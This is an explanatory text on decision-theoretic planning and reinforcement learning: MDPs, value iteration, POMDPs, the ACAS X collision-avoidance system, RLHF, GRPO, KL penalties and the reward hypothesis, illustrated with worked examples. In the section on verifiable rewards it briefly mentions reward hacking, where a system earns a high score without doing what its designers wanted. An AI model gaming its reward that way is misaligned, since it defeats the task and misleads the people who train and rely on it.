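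The discount factor γ can represent an interest rate, since money earned sooner can be invested, or the chance that the process continues for another step. Boutilier and colleagues warn that in many realistic AI problems neither interpretation applies and there is little reason to value later rewards less. Discounting is then mostly a mathematical convenience, although it can change which policy is best.

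### The Bellman equation

Let G be the return from now on and G′ the return from the next step on. Taking a factor of γ out of every term after the first gives

G = *r*₁ + γ(*r*₂ + γ*r*₃ + …) = *r*₁ + γG′

The value function V^π(*s*) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state *s* and follows policy π. Averaging both sides of the equation over everything that might happen gives

V^π(*s*) = R(*s*, π(*s*)) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, π(*s*)) V^π(*s′*)

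where the sum runs over the possible next states. This step uses the Markov property, because the expected return from *s′* is the same however the agent got there.

Suppose the owner never repairs the machine. A worn machine is then worth V = 2 + 0.9V, so V = 20. A working machine is worth V = 10 + 0.9(0.5V + 0.5 × 20), so V is about 34.5.

For the best policy, Bellman reasoned that whatever the first action is, the agent should continue in the best way from wherever it ends up. The optimal value function V* therefore satisfies

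V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) V*(*s′*)]

The expression in square brackets, usually written Q*(*s*, *a*), is the value of taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knows V* can act well by looking one step ahead and applying the MEU principle, because V* already includes the value of everything that happens later.

### Value iteration

The difficulty is that V* appears on both sides. Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution:

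1. Give every state an arbitrary value, such as 0.
2. For every state and action, add the immediate reward to γ times the average value of the next state, using the current values.
3. Set each state's new value to the highest result among its actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change, then choose the best action in each state.

For the machine, the sweeps go as follows:

| Sweep | Working: run | Worn: run | Worn: repair |
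|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | −5 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Limit | 53.4 | 40.8 | 43.1 |

Because the values started at 0, the first sweep gives the right answer for an owner with one step left, who would gain nothing from a repair. With two steps left, running the worn machine twice is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, while repairing it and then running it is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. Repair therefore becomes the better choice on the second sweep and remains so. The final values are about 53.4 for a working machine and 43.1 for a worn one, compared with 34.5 and 20 if the owner never repairs the machine.

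Each sweep reduces the largest error to at most 0.9 times its previous size. Bringing both values within 0.3 of their limits takes about 50 sweeps, even though the best policy was already clear after two. Policy iteration, an alternative due to Ronald Howard, calculates the value of the current policy exactly, switches to any action that looks better under those values, and repeats. Suppose it starts from "never repair". The worn machine's value is 20 under this policy, but repairing it now would give −5 + 0.9 × 34.5 = 26.1. Policy iteration therefore switches to repair, and then finds nothing further to improve.

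If the discount factor γ is below about 0.61, the owner should never repair the machine, because the later earnings count for too little to cover the cost of the repair.

With two states, a planner could have compared both policies, but comparing every policy soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves in each square has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, policies, but a sweep of value iteration considers only 400 pairs of state and action. A planner can also update one state at a time, starting near the rewards, so that useful values spread without a full sweep.

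### Policies and plans

The logical planners of early AI produced a fixed sequence of actions. Boutilier and colleagues show that the problems these planners solved are a special kind of MDP, in which the result of every action is certain and only reaching the goal earns a reward. A policy is more general than a fixed sequence because it specifies an action for every state, including those the agent reaches by bad luck.

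One example is an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. The job has no final goal, since new requests keep arriving. If people often ask for coffee and delays matter, the robot should wait in the coffee room before anyone asks. A planner that stopped once it had met every current request would have no reason to send the robot there.

A deadline makes the best action depend on the time left. In a simplified version of the robot's problem, the robot earns 3 for each step with no outstanding coffee request and 1 for each step with no mail waiting, but an attempt to deliver coffee succeeds only 30% of the time. With two steps left, the robot should pick up the mail, which it is certain to deliver. With three steps left, it should get the coffee, because it will have two chances to deliver it.

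### Acting on beliefs

So far the agent has known which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), it receives only observations, which may be incomplete or wrong. What it has seen in the past then matters, but it need not remember every detail. It can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state, and update it after each step. If *b* is the old belief, the new one after action *a* and observation *o* is

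*b′*(*s′*) ∝ P(*o* | *s′*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The agent uses the sum to predict where the action has led, then uses the first factor to correct the prediction by Bayes's rule. The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The office robot has a sensor that detects mail 92% of the time when mail is waiting and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when none is. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that mail is waiting. If the sensor detects mail, the probability rises to (0.2 × 0.92) / (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 82%. If it detects none, the probability falls to about 2%.

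The belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its choice, so a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. The Bellman equation still applies, and the agent can use it to decide when to seek information. Suppose a machine's owner thinks the machine is 50% likely to be worn and cannot check its condition now, but will see it from the next step on. Suppose also that repairing a working machine wastes 5 and leaves it working.

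- Running it is worth 0.5 × 53.4 + 0.5 × 40.8 = 47.1.
- Repairing it is worth 43.1 whatever its condition.
- Inspecting it first, then running it if it works and repairing it if it is worn, is worth 0.5 × 53.4 + 0.5 × 43.1 = 48.3, before the cost of the inspection.

The owner should therefore pay up to about 1.2 for an inspection. This is the value of information, the gain in expected utility from knowing something before choosing. If the owner were already certain whether the machine was worn or working, an inspection would be worth nothing because it could not change the decision. Free information never has a negative value for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and can ignore what it learns. Levine observes that a utility maximiser values information only as a means to better choices, so it needs no separate reward for curiosity.

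*12.4 The Value of Information and Control* makes a similar calculation for a fire alarm that someone may have tampered with. A sensor that detected tampering would add at most 1.7 to expected utility, so installing it is worth no more than that. The same source defines the value of control as the gain from being able to set something that was previously left to chance. If the machine's owner could prevent all wear, a working machine would be worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, so this control would be worth about 46.6.

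### Why exact planning breaks down

Value iteration takes time roughly proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, and the number of states grows quickly as features are added. The office robot's world has six features. The robot's location and the tidiness of the laboratory have five possible values each, and the other four features are yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, which gives 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. Adding another 20 yes-or-no features would give more than 400 million.

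POMDPs are even harder to solve, because even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. Boutilier and colleagues report that the computation needed to find the best policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For problems that never end, no algorithm can find even an approximately optimal policy in every case. These are worst cases, and Boutilier and colleagues describe three ways to exploit the regularities of more ordinary problems.

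The first is a factored model, which uses the belief networks of the 1980s to describe how each feature changes. A full table for the office robot's "move counterclockwise" action has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. A network needs only 66 numbers, because moving affects only the robot's location and the other features change independently of one another. This case is unusually favourable, since features often interact. If the robot also delivers coffee whenever it reaches the office, for example, the network needs 118 numbers.

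A planner that expands the network into its 400 states saves no computing time, even if the network's description is short. Abstraction avoids this expansion by treating many states as one. The planner starts with groups of states that have the same reward, then works backwards and splits a group only where its members differ in value. In one manufacturing problem with 1.7 million states, the optimal value function took only 178 distinct values, and a program that shared the repeated parts solved it in seven minutes. On problems designed so that every state had a different value, the same method was about 20 times slower than ordinary planning. Boutilier and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tried these methods on real-world problems.

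A rougher kind of abstraction drops whole features. If coffee matters far more than mail or tidiness, the model can keep only the robot's location, whether someone wants coffee and whether the robot is carrying any, which leaves 20 states instead of 400. The resulting policy is easy to find but ignores the mail. This method can also keep a feature that affects the reward but that the robot can't influence, while dropping a less important one that it can.

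Decomposition splits a problem into parts, solves them separately and combines the answers. A delivery robot's planner might divide a building into wings and calculate the value of leaving each wing by each door. It might instead treat delivering coffee and delivering mail as two parallel processes. Decomposition works well if the parts have little effect on one another, but badly if the robot must constantly choose between them.

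### Searching by sampling

An agent doesn't need a policy for states it will never reach. It can start from its present state and build a tree of possible actions and results, then work back from the ends of the tree to find the best first action. But if each of ten actions has ten possible results, a tree ten steps deep has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, branches.

Sampling reduces the work. The planner uses a simulator to draw some of the possible results at random instead of considering all of them. Monte Carlo tree search also concentrates the samples on promising actions. It repeats four steps:

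1. Selection: starting from the present state, follow the existing tree, choosing an action at each state and letting the simulator draw the result.
2. Expansion: on reaching a state outside the tree, add it.
3. Simulation: continue from there with a quick, often random policy, or simply estimate the state's value.
4. Backup: include the resulting return in the average for every action along the path.

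When time runs out, the agent usually takes the first action that the search has tried most often.

In a common version, the selection step picks the action with the highest value of

average return + *c* × √(ln N / *n*)

where N is the number of visits to the state, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and *c* sets how strongly it favours neglected actions. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a state 100 times. One action has an average return of 0.6 over 80 tries and another has 0.5 over 20. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the second action next, in case its early results were unlucky. As the tries accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the averages decide. The Go program AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions.

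With sampling, the amount of computation depends much less on the number of states, but the search still handles distant consequences poorly and may miss rare ones. If an action causes a disaster once in a thousand times, 100 samples of its result have about a 90% chance of containing no disaster.

For POMDPs, a planner can also sample from the agent's current belief. *POrTAL* (2025) describes DESPOT, an algorithm that draws a small set of scenarios from the belief and builds a tree that covers only those. Such planners usually work online. As *Tru-POMDP* (2025) explains, the agent carries out only the first action of its plan, updates its belief from what it observes, and plans again, perhaps once a second.

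### Planning in aircraft and robots

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the clearest current uses of decision-theoretic planning. The older system, TCAS, uses if-then rules, like the expert systems of the 1970s. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and tells the pilot to climb or descend if the aircraft will pass too close to each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it and 62 when both do and their pilots comply. But the rules produce many needless alerts in crowded airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict the effect of changing one.

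Its successor, ACAS X, treats the problem as an MDP. In the version for large aircraft, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Using that one time to summarise all the horizontal information keeps the number of states manageable. The model includes random manoeuvres by the other aircraft and delays in the pilot's response. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert carries a small one.

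*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes how the developers solve the MDP on the ground by value iteration and load the resulting table of action values onto the aircraft. In flight, the system averages those values over the possible positions of both aircraft, weighted by probability, and picks the action with the highest average. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude but are still some distance apart, the best policy is to wait, because it is not yet clear which will end up above the other.

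This averaging is a shortcut, since the stored values are calculated as if the agent will know the true state from the next step on. A planner that uses it therefore never gives up utility to gain information that would help only later. That probably matters little for ACAS X, because its sensors operate whatever advice the pilot receives, but it would matter for a robot that had to move to make observations. When several aircraft approach at once, ACAS X uses a form of decomposition, in which it calculates each action's expected utility against each aircraft separately and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. This rule is cautious, and it does not necessarily maximise expected utility for the whole encounter.

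People still had to decide what they wanted the optimisation to achieve. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months in which the developers alternated between simulating the system and adjusting it to balance safety against unnecessary alerts. Standards bodies have since accepted ACAS X, although regulators still required TCAS in 2025. Researchers are still working to shrink the tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) concerns the version for unmanned aircraft, which uses seven variables to choose between two strengths of left turn, two of right turn and no alert. Binary decision diagrams are closely related to the shared structures used to solve the problem with 1.7 million states.

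Robotics research relies more on online planning. *POrTAL* is aimed at household and search-and-rescue robots that don't know where to find what they need, and *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) applies online POMDP planning to intercepting a target in a crowd. *POMDPPlanners* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) presents a software package for comparing such planners, including on safety-critical tasks. These are research systems and have had far less testing than ACAS X. A POMDP also requires a list of every possible state, action and observation, which *Tru-POMDP* notes limits the method to closed domains. Aviation largely avoids this problem because engineers can write such a list for two aircraft, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may encounter things that nobody thought to include.

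## How does reinforcement learning maximise return without being told how the world works?

Value iteration gave the factory machine's owner the best repair policy, but only because the owner knew how often a working machine wears out and what every action earns. Someone who has just bought an unfamiliar machine knows neither, and can only run it or repair it and see what happens. Reinforcement learning (RL) is meant for this situation. Poole and Mackworth's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes it as extending decision-theoretic planning to problems where nobody has specified the transition and reward models. RL still aims for the highest expected return, so it is another application of MEU, as Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024).

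An agent can count how often each result follows each action, build a model from the counts and plan with it. The methods below learn values directly from experience, or adjust the policy itself, without building a model.

### Learning from single steps

The simplest way to estimate a state's value under a fixed policy is to follow the policy many times and average the returns. This works but is slow, because the agent must wait until each attempt ends and because the returns vary a lot between attempts.

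Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, corrects the estimate after every step. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′* and receives reward *r*, it calculates a target, *r* + γV(*s′*), and moves its old estimate part of the way there:

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + η[*r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*)]

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The target has the same form as the Bellman equation, except that it uses the one next state the agent saw instead of an average over all possible next states.

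Suppose the owner never repairs the machine and currently values a working machine at 30 and a worn one at 20. Running the working machine earns 10. If it still works afterwards, the target is 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37. If it has worn out, the target is 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves to 30.7 in the first case and 29.8 in the second. Each case happens half the time, so the targets average 32.5, which is what the Bellman equation gives with the same estimates. The owner doesn't need to know the 50% probability, because it determines how often each target occurs.

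### Q-learning

TD learning evaluates a policy without improving it. State values alone also don't tell the owner whether to run or repair, since comparing the two means knowing where each one leads. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, deals with both problems by storing a value for every pair of state and action:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + η[*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

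where the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the next state.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, Q(worn, repair) is 0 and the best value in the working state is 10. The owner pays 5 to repair the machine and finds it working. The target is −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, so the new value is 0 + 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2. The value of repairing went up even though the repair lost money, because it led to a state the owner already considered good. If nothing else changed, further repairs would raise the value to 3, then 3.5. But the value of a working machine also rises as the owner learns, and Q(worn, repair) ends up at 43.1, the figure from value iteration.

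Q-learning uses the best next action in its target, even if the agent then takes a different one. An agent can therefore learn the optimal policy while following a worse one, or from old records of another system's behaviour. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent takes next, so it learns the value of the agent's current policy, including its exploratory actions.

### Exploration and exploitation

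An agent that always takes the action with the highest current value may never find the best one. Suppose the owner starts with every value at 0 and runs the worn machine first. The reward of 2 raises Q(worn, run) to 1 while Q(worn, repair) stays at 0, so an owner who only exploits what they know will never pay for a repair. Their estimate for running a worn machine will climb to 20, which is correct for someone who never repairs it, but they won't discover that repairing is worth more than twice as much.

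In *Exploration and Exploitation*, Poole and Mackworth describe the usual ways to make an agent explore. An ε-greedy agent acts at random a small fraction ε of the time, but these experiments are spread evenly over promising and hopeless actions. A softmax agent instead chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value. At a "temperature" τ of 1, it takes an action valued 2 lower than another about 14% as often. An agent can also start with estimates that are too high, so that untried actions look attractive until it has tried them. But if results are random, an unlucky early result can put the agent off a good action permanently. Thompson sampling accounts for the uncertainty in each estimate. The agent draws a plausible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw.

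In principle, MEU determines how much an agent should explore. The agent can treat the unknown probabilities as a hidden part of the state, which turns learning into a POMDP, and value an experiment for the information it provides. Murphy points out that solving this POMDP would give the optimal balance between exploration and exploitation, but exact solutions can be computed only for small cases. Most of the theory of exploration concerns problems with a single state. Poole and Mackworth say that when rewards are delayed, designers typically have to test what works.

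Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the optimal values if the agent keeps a separate value for every state and action, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and shrinks its learning rate at a suitable speed, such as 1/*n* on the *n*th update. With a fixed rate of 0.5, the value of running a working machine would keep fluctuating, because half of each new estimate would come from the latest random result. Choosing actions purely at random is enough for convergence, though it can take an extremely long time.

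The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, which large problems need because they have too many values to store in a table. Adjusting a network to fit one target also shifts the other targets, and the values can grow without limit. TD methods still produced some of RL's early successes, and Silver and Sutton credit them with superhuman play in backgammon in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

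### Adjusting the policy directly

A policy-gradient method skips the values and changes the policy's own settings. Let θ be those settings, such as the weights of a neural network, and let π(*a*) be the probability that the policy gives to action *a*. For an agent that acts only once, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(*a*) R(*a*)

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which changing θ raises J fastest. The reward for an action does not depend on θ, so

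∇J = Σ ∇π(*a*) R(*a*)

Now multiply and divide each term by π(*a*), and use the fact that ∇π/π = ∇log π:

∇J = Σ π(*a*) R(*a*) ∇log π(*a*) = E[R(*a*) ∇log π(*a*)]

The last expression is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the agent can estimate it by acting and recording the rewards.

When there are several steps, the probability of a whole course of events is a product of the policy's probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The transition terms do not depend on the policy's parameters θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out of the formula, leaving the return multiplied by the sum of ∇log π over the actions taken. The agent can therefore improve its expected return without knowing or estimating the transition probabilities.

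When a course of action scores well, the update makes each action in it more likely, and the higher the return, the larger the increase. Ronald Williams published this algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Its gradient estimates are noisy, and if every return is positive, even a poor action becomes more likely whenever the agent tries it. Designers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each return. This leaves the gradient estimate the same on average but makes it less noisy, and an action that scores below the baseline becomes less likely.

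Suppose a policy has one setting, θ, and answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), currently 25%. A right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the baseline is 0.25. With a learning rate of 1, a single right answer raises the probability to about 37%, while a single wrong answer also raises it, but only to about 26%.

Policy gradient methods move towards a local maximum of expected return, which may not be the highest. They also learn nothing about actions the policy never takes.

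### Language models as policies

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, so, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) puts it, the model is the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that Q-learning is harder to apply, because a language model's design represents a policy and not a value function. The parts of the MDP, which *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out in much the same way, are:

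- state: the prompt and all the text so far
- action: the next token
- transition: adding that token to the text
- reward: usually nothing until the answer is complete, then one score for the whole of it

For a model that only answers questions, the transitions are known, and training has to discover which texts score well. But when a model browses the web or runs programs, the state also includes the results, which may be unpredictable, and some actions cannot be undone.

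RL comes late in the training of a language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Murphy gives several reasons for adding RL, including that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and that a model trained on rewards can go beyond any example people can supply.

### Rewards from human comparisons

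Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or poem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers learn one from people's choices:

1. Generate two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Repeat this for many prompts.
2. Train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).
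3. Use RL to train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

A gap of 1 between two scores means that the first answer should win 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, as it is for a utility function, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the method from OpenAI's InstructGPT to ChatGPT, which brought it to the public in November 2022. Developers have since replaced many of the human judges with language models that follow written instructions on what to prefer.

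### Rewards from a checker

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often mark a model's answer by comparing it with the known result or by running the model's code against tests. Using that mark as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in January 2025 to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to produce long chains of reasoning before answering. The reward came from fixed rules about accuracy and format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers avoided a learned reward model because they found it might lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

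DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a policy gradient method whose baseline takes little compute. The model answers each question several times, and the baseline is the group's average reward. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The original version also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation.

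*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) identifies two weaknesses. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The single score also doesn't show where an answer went wrong, so training makes the sound steps in a failed attempt less likely along with the mistake.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from Xiaomi, another Chinese company, describes a recent training run in unusual detail. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts, averaging between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens each. RL for the larger of the two models cost $2.6 million, split almost equally between generating attempts and updating the model, with 12.7% spent on grading. During the run, its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

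The rewards in this run come from both programs that check the work and language models that judge it, sometimes for the same task. Tests mark most of the code. For office work, the score comes from a list of yes-or-no items, some checked by a program and others judged by a language model. For web page design, a grader compares the attempts with one another. A grader can also distinguish between attempts that all pass the same tests, which steers the model towards shorter and better solutions. But in cybersecurity tasks, where the model must trigger a known flaw in a program, Xiaomi rejected language models as judges because they gave different verdicts on the same input. Instead, a checker accepts an attempt only if the program crashes in the right place and in the right way.

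### Staying close to the starting policy

A model trained only to raise its score can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

E[reward] − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The starting policy is the model before RL. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the reward selects for success at the task, while the penalty keeps the model near the language it learned earlier.

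This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

(starting probability of *y*) × e^(R(*y*)/β)

Suppose the starting model is right 25% of the time, and right and wrong answers get rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy is right 48% of the time if β is 1, 71% if it is 0.5, and more than 99.9% if it is 0.1. Right answers keep their proportions relative to one another, so a model that could produce several correct proofs should go on producing all of them. Without the penalty, a model that always gave the same correct proof would score just as well. An answer that the starting model would never give still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

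*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) still presents the penalised formula as standard, but developers differ in whether and how they apply it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because the two models would not fit in memory together, and the objective in *MiMo-V2.6* has no penalty either. These are engineering decisions about stable training and cost, and they don't settle whether the penalty also makes a system safer.

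### How much of this is maximising expected utility?

The description fits best when a checker supplies the reward and there is no penalty. A right answer then has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, so maximising expected reward means maximising the probability of success, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) observes. Even then, the training process maximises reward only approximately, and Levine stresses that the model it produces need not seek reward itself.

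Scores from human comparisons are further from utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. A utility reflects the risks someone would accept to get an outcome, whereas the gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other. If 99% of judges reject an answer with an obvious typing error, the gap is about 4.6. If only 60% reject a medical answer with a dangerous mistake, the gap is about 0.4. Averaging such scores therefore counts the typing error as more than ten times as bad as the medical mistake. The judges also rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe in advance with a person who reports how the cake tasted. They argue that only the second kind of signal lets a system discover ideas its judges would have underrated.

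Details of the algorithm can also change the objective. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a lone success in 16 attempts counts almost four times as much as each success when eight of the 16 succeed. Training then no longer maximises average reward, because very hard and very easy questions carry extra weight. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *Aryabhata 2* both omit the division.

The KL penalty departs from MEU in a more basic way. Suppose two answers both earn 1 and the starting model gives each half the time. With β at 0.1, a policy that keeps this mixture scores 1, while a policy that always gives the same one of the two scores about 0.93. By the independence axiom, an expected-utility maximiser indifferent between the two answers would also be indifferent between either answer and any mixture of the two. Murphy shows that the penalised formula can also be read as Bayesian updating, in which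 the starting policy is the prior and high-reward answers count as better supported by the evidence. On that reading, training should ideally produce a whole distribution of answers, and a model that gave only its best answer would have been optimised too far.

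## Can every goal be written as a reward to be added up?

Rewards for individual answers cannot by themselves produce a preference for mixtures, such as the one the KL penalty creates. RL researchers have usually treated such cases as exceptions. In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives as it acts. If he was right, a suitable reward exists for every goal, even when a designer hasn't found it.

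In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim is about the abilities an agent would need to pursue a goal, while the reward hypothesis is about which goals a designer can state as reward, so either could be true without the other. Bowling, Martin and colleagues note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that Sutton's version of the hypothesis matters a great deal to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because if it holds, solving RL would be sufficient for building AI.

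### From whole histories to single steps

A history is the sequence of everything an agent observes and does. If the agent's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. Reinforcement learning also requires a reward for each step, and the rewards in a history must add up to its utility.

Rewards that add up to the utility of a whole history always exist. Let the reward for a step be the utility of the history including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. When these rewards are added, the utilities of the shorter histories cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step then depends on all the earlier steps. If each step can go in ten ways, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps, far too many for an agent to learn a separate reward for each.

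Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward can depend on the latest step alone exactly when the agent's preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. They have published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The axiom gives each possible step *t* a discount factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. For any histories A and B, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles:

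- *t* followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise B
- *t* followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)), and otherwise A

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(*t*) is 1. Suppose the agent will get either history A or history B, each with a 50% chance, and the step *t* will delay one of them. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to which one is delayed, even if it greatly prefers A to B, because it has a 50% chance of going through *t* either way.

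Suppose that a concert is worth 10, an evening at home is worth 2 and a wait in the rain is worth −1. There is an even chance of either evening, and the wait comes before only one of them. If γ(*t*) is 1, the average is (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 when the concert is delayed and (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 when the evening at home is delayed. With a lower γ(*t*), the wait also shrinks the difference between the two evenings. At 0.9, the delayed concert is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the delayed evening at home is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, so the difference falls from 8 to 7.2. The wait has to shrink every difference by the same factor, and it can never reverse a preference.

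To derive the reward, let A be any history *h* and let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Write *r*(*t*) for the utility of the step *t* alone, and *t·h* for *t* followed by *h*. The two gambles then have the same expected utility only if

u(*t·h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)u(*h*)

This is the recursion behind the Bellman equation, except that the discount can vary from step to step. A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a constant γ of 1 gives a plain sum, and a γ of 0 at a particular step ends the episode there.

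The theorem builds on two earlier results. Pitis (2019) argued that a fixed discount factor excludes some preferences that seem rational, and gave three further axioms under which the discount can depend on the state and action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, assumed memorylessness, meaning that an agent's ranking of possible futures does not depend on what came before. Under this axiom, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything after it. The multiplier can be greater than 1, so later rewards can be weighted up as well as down. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1.

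### A goal that no step-wise reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues found simple tasks that break these conditions (*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, 2021). One has the same structure as packing a pair of shoes. A robot takes one shoe from each of two benches, and each bench offers a left shoe and a right shoe. Taking one left and one right is good, in either order, but two left shoes or two right shoes are useless.

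Suppose the robot receives reward *a* for taking a left shoe and *b* for a right shoe at the first bench, and *c* and *d* respectively at the second, with any discount already included. The total reward is *a* + *d* or *b* + *c* for the two good results, and *a* + *c* or *b* + *d* for the two bad ones. Each pair of totals sums to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the good results cannot both have a higher total than both bad ones. The task breaks the fifth axiom because changing the first shoe reverses the robot's preference about the second.

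The difficulty disappears if the state at the second bench includes the shoe already in the box, because the robot can then receive 1 for completing a pair and 0 otherwise. Another example from Abel and colleagues is a robot on a grid that may go in any of four directions as long as it never turns. No reward based only on position makes exactly those four policies the best, but if the state also includes the robot's last move, the robot can receive a reward for repeating it.

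Goals that no suitable reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that had a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For any given task and environment, a fairly fast algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

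A designer who wants only one particular policy has an easier problem. If the policy picks a definite action in each state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

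They also describe tasks that depend on what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known building, a designer can list the rooms from which the robot can get back and penalise it for entering any other. But that list would be wrong for a different building, and no single reward function works in every building. This is a serious limitation for RL, which is meant for environments that the designer does not fully understand.

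### Aversion to risk

An agent may reasonably prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility can represent this preference. But Skalse and Abate proved that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no step-by-step reward has a discounted sum equal to the logarithm of the original return, or to any other standard risk-averse utility of it, in every possible course of events. The only possible changes are to multiply every return by the same positive number and to add the same constant to each.

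In Bernoulli's theory, utility is the logarithm of wealth. When someone with 1,000 ducats gains another 1,000, the logarithm of their wealth rises by 0.69, but a second gain of 1,000 raises it by only 0.41. The same event needs two different rewards, so the reward must depend on how much the person already has. If the state includes their wealth, the reward can be the rise in its logarithm, and an undiscounted sum of these rewards gives the right utility. This kind of risk aversion satisfies the four basic axioms and violates only the fifth.

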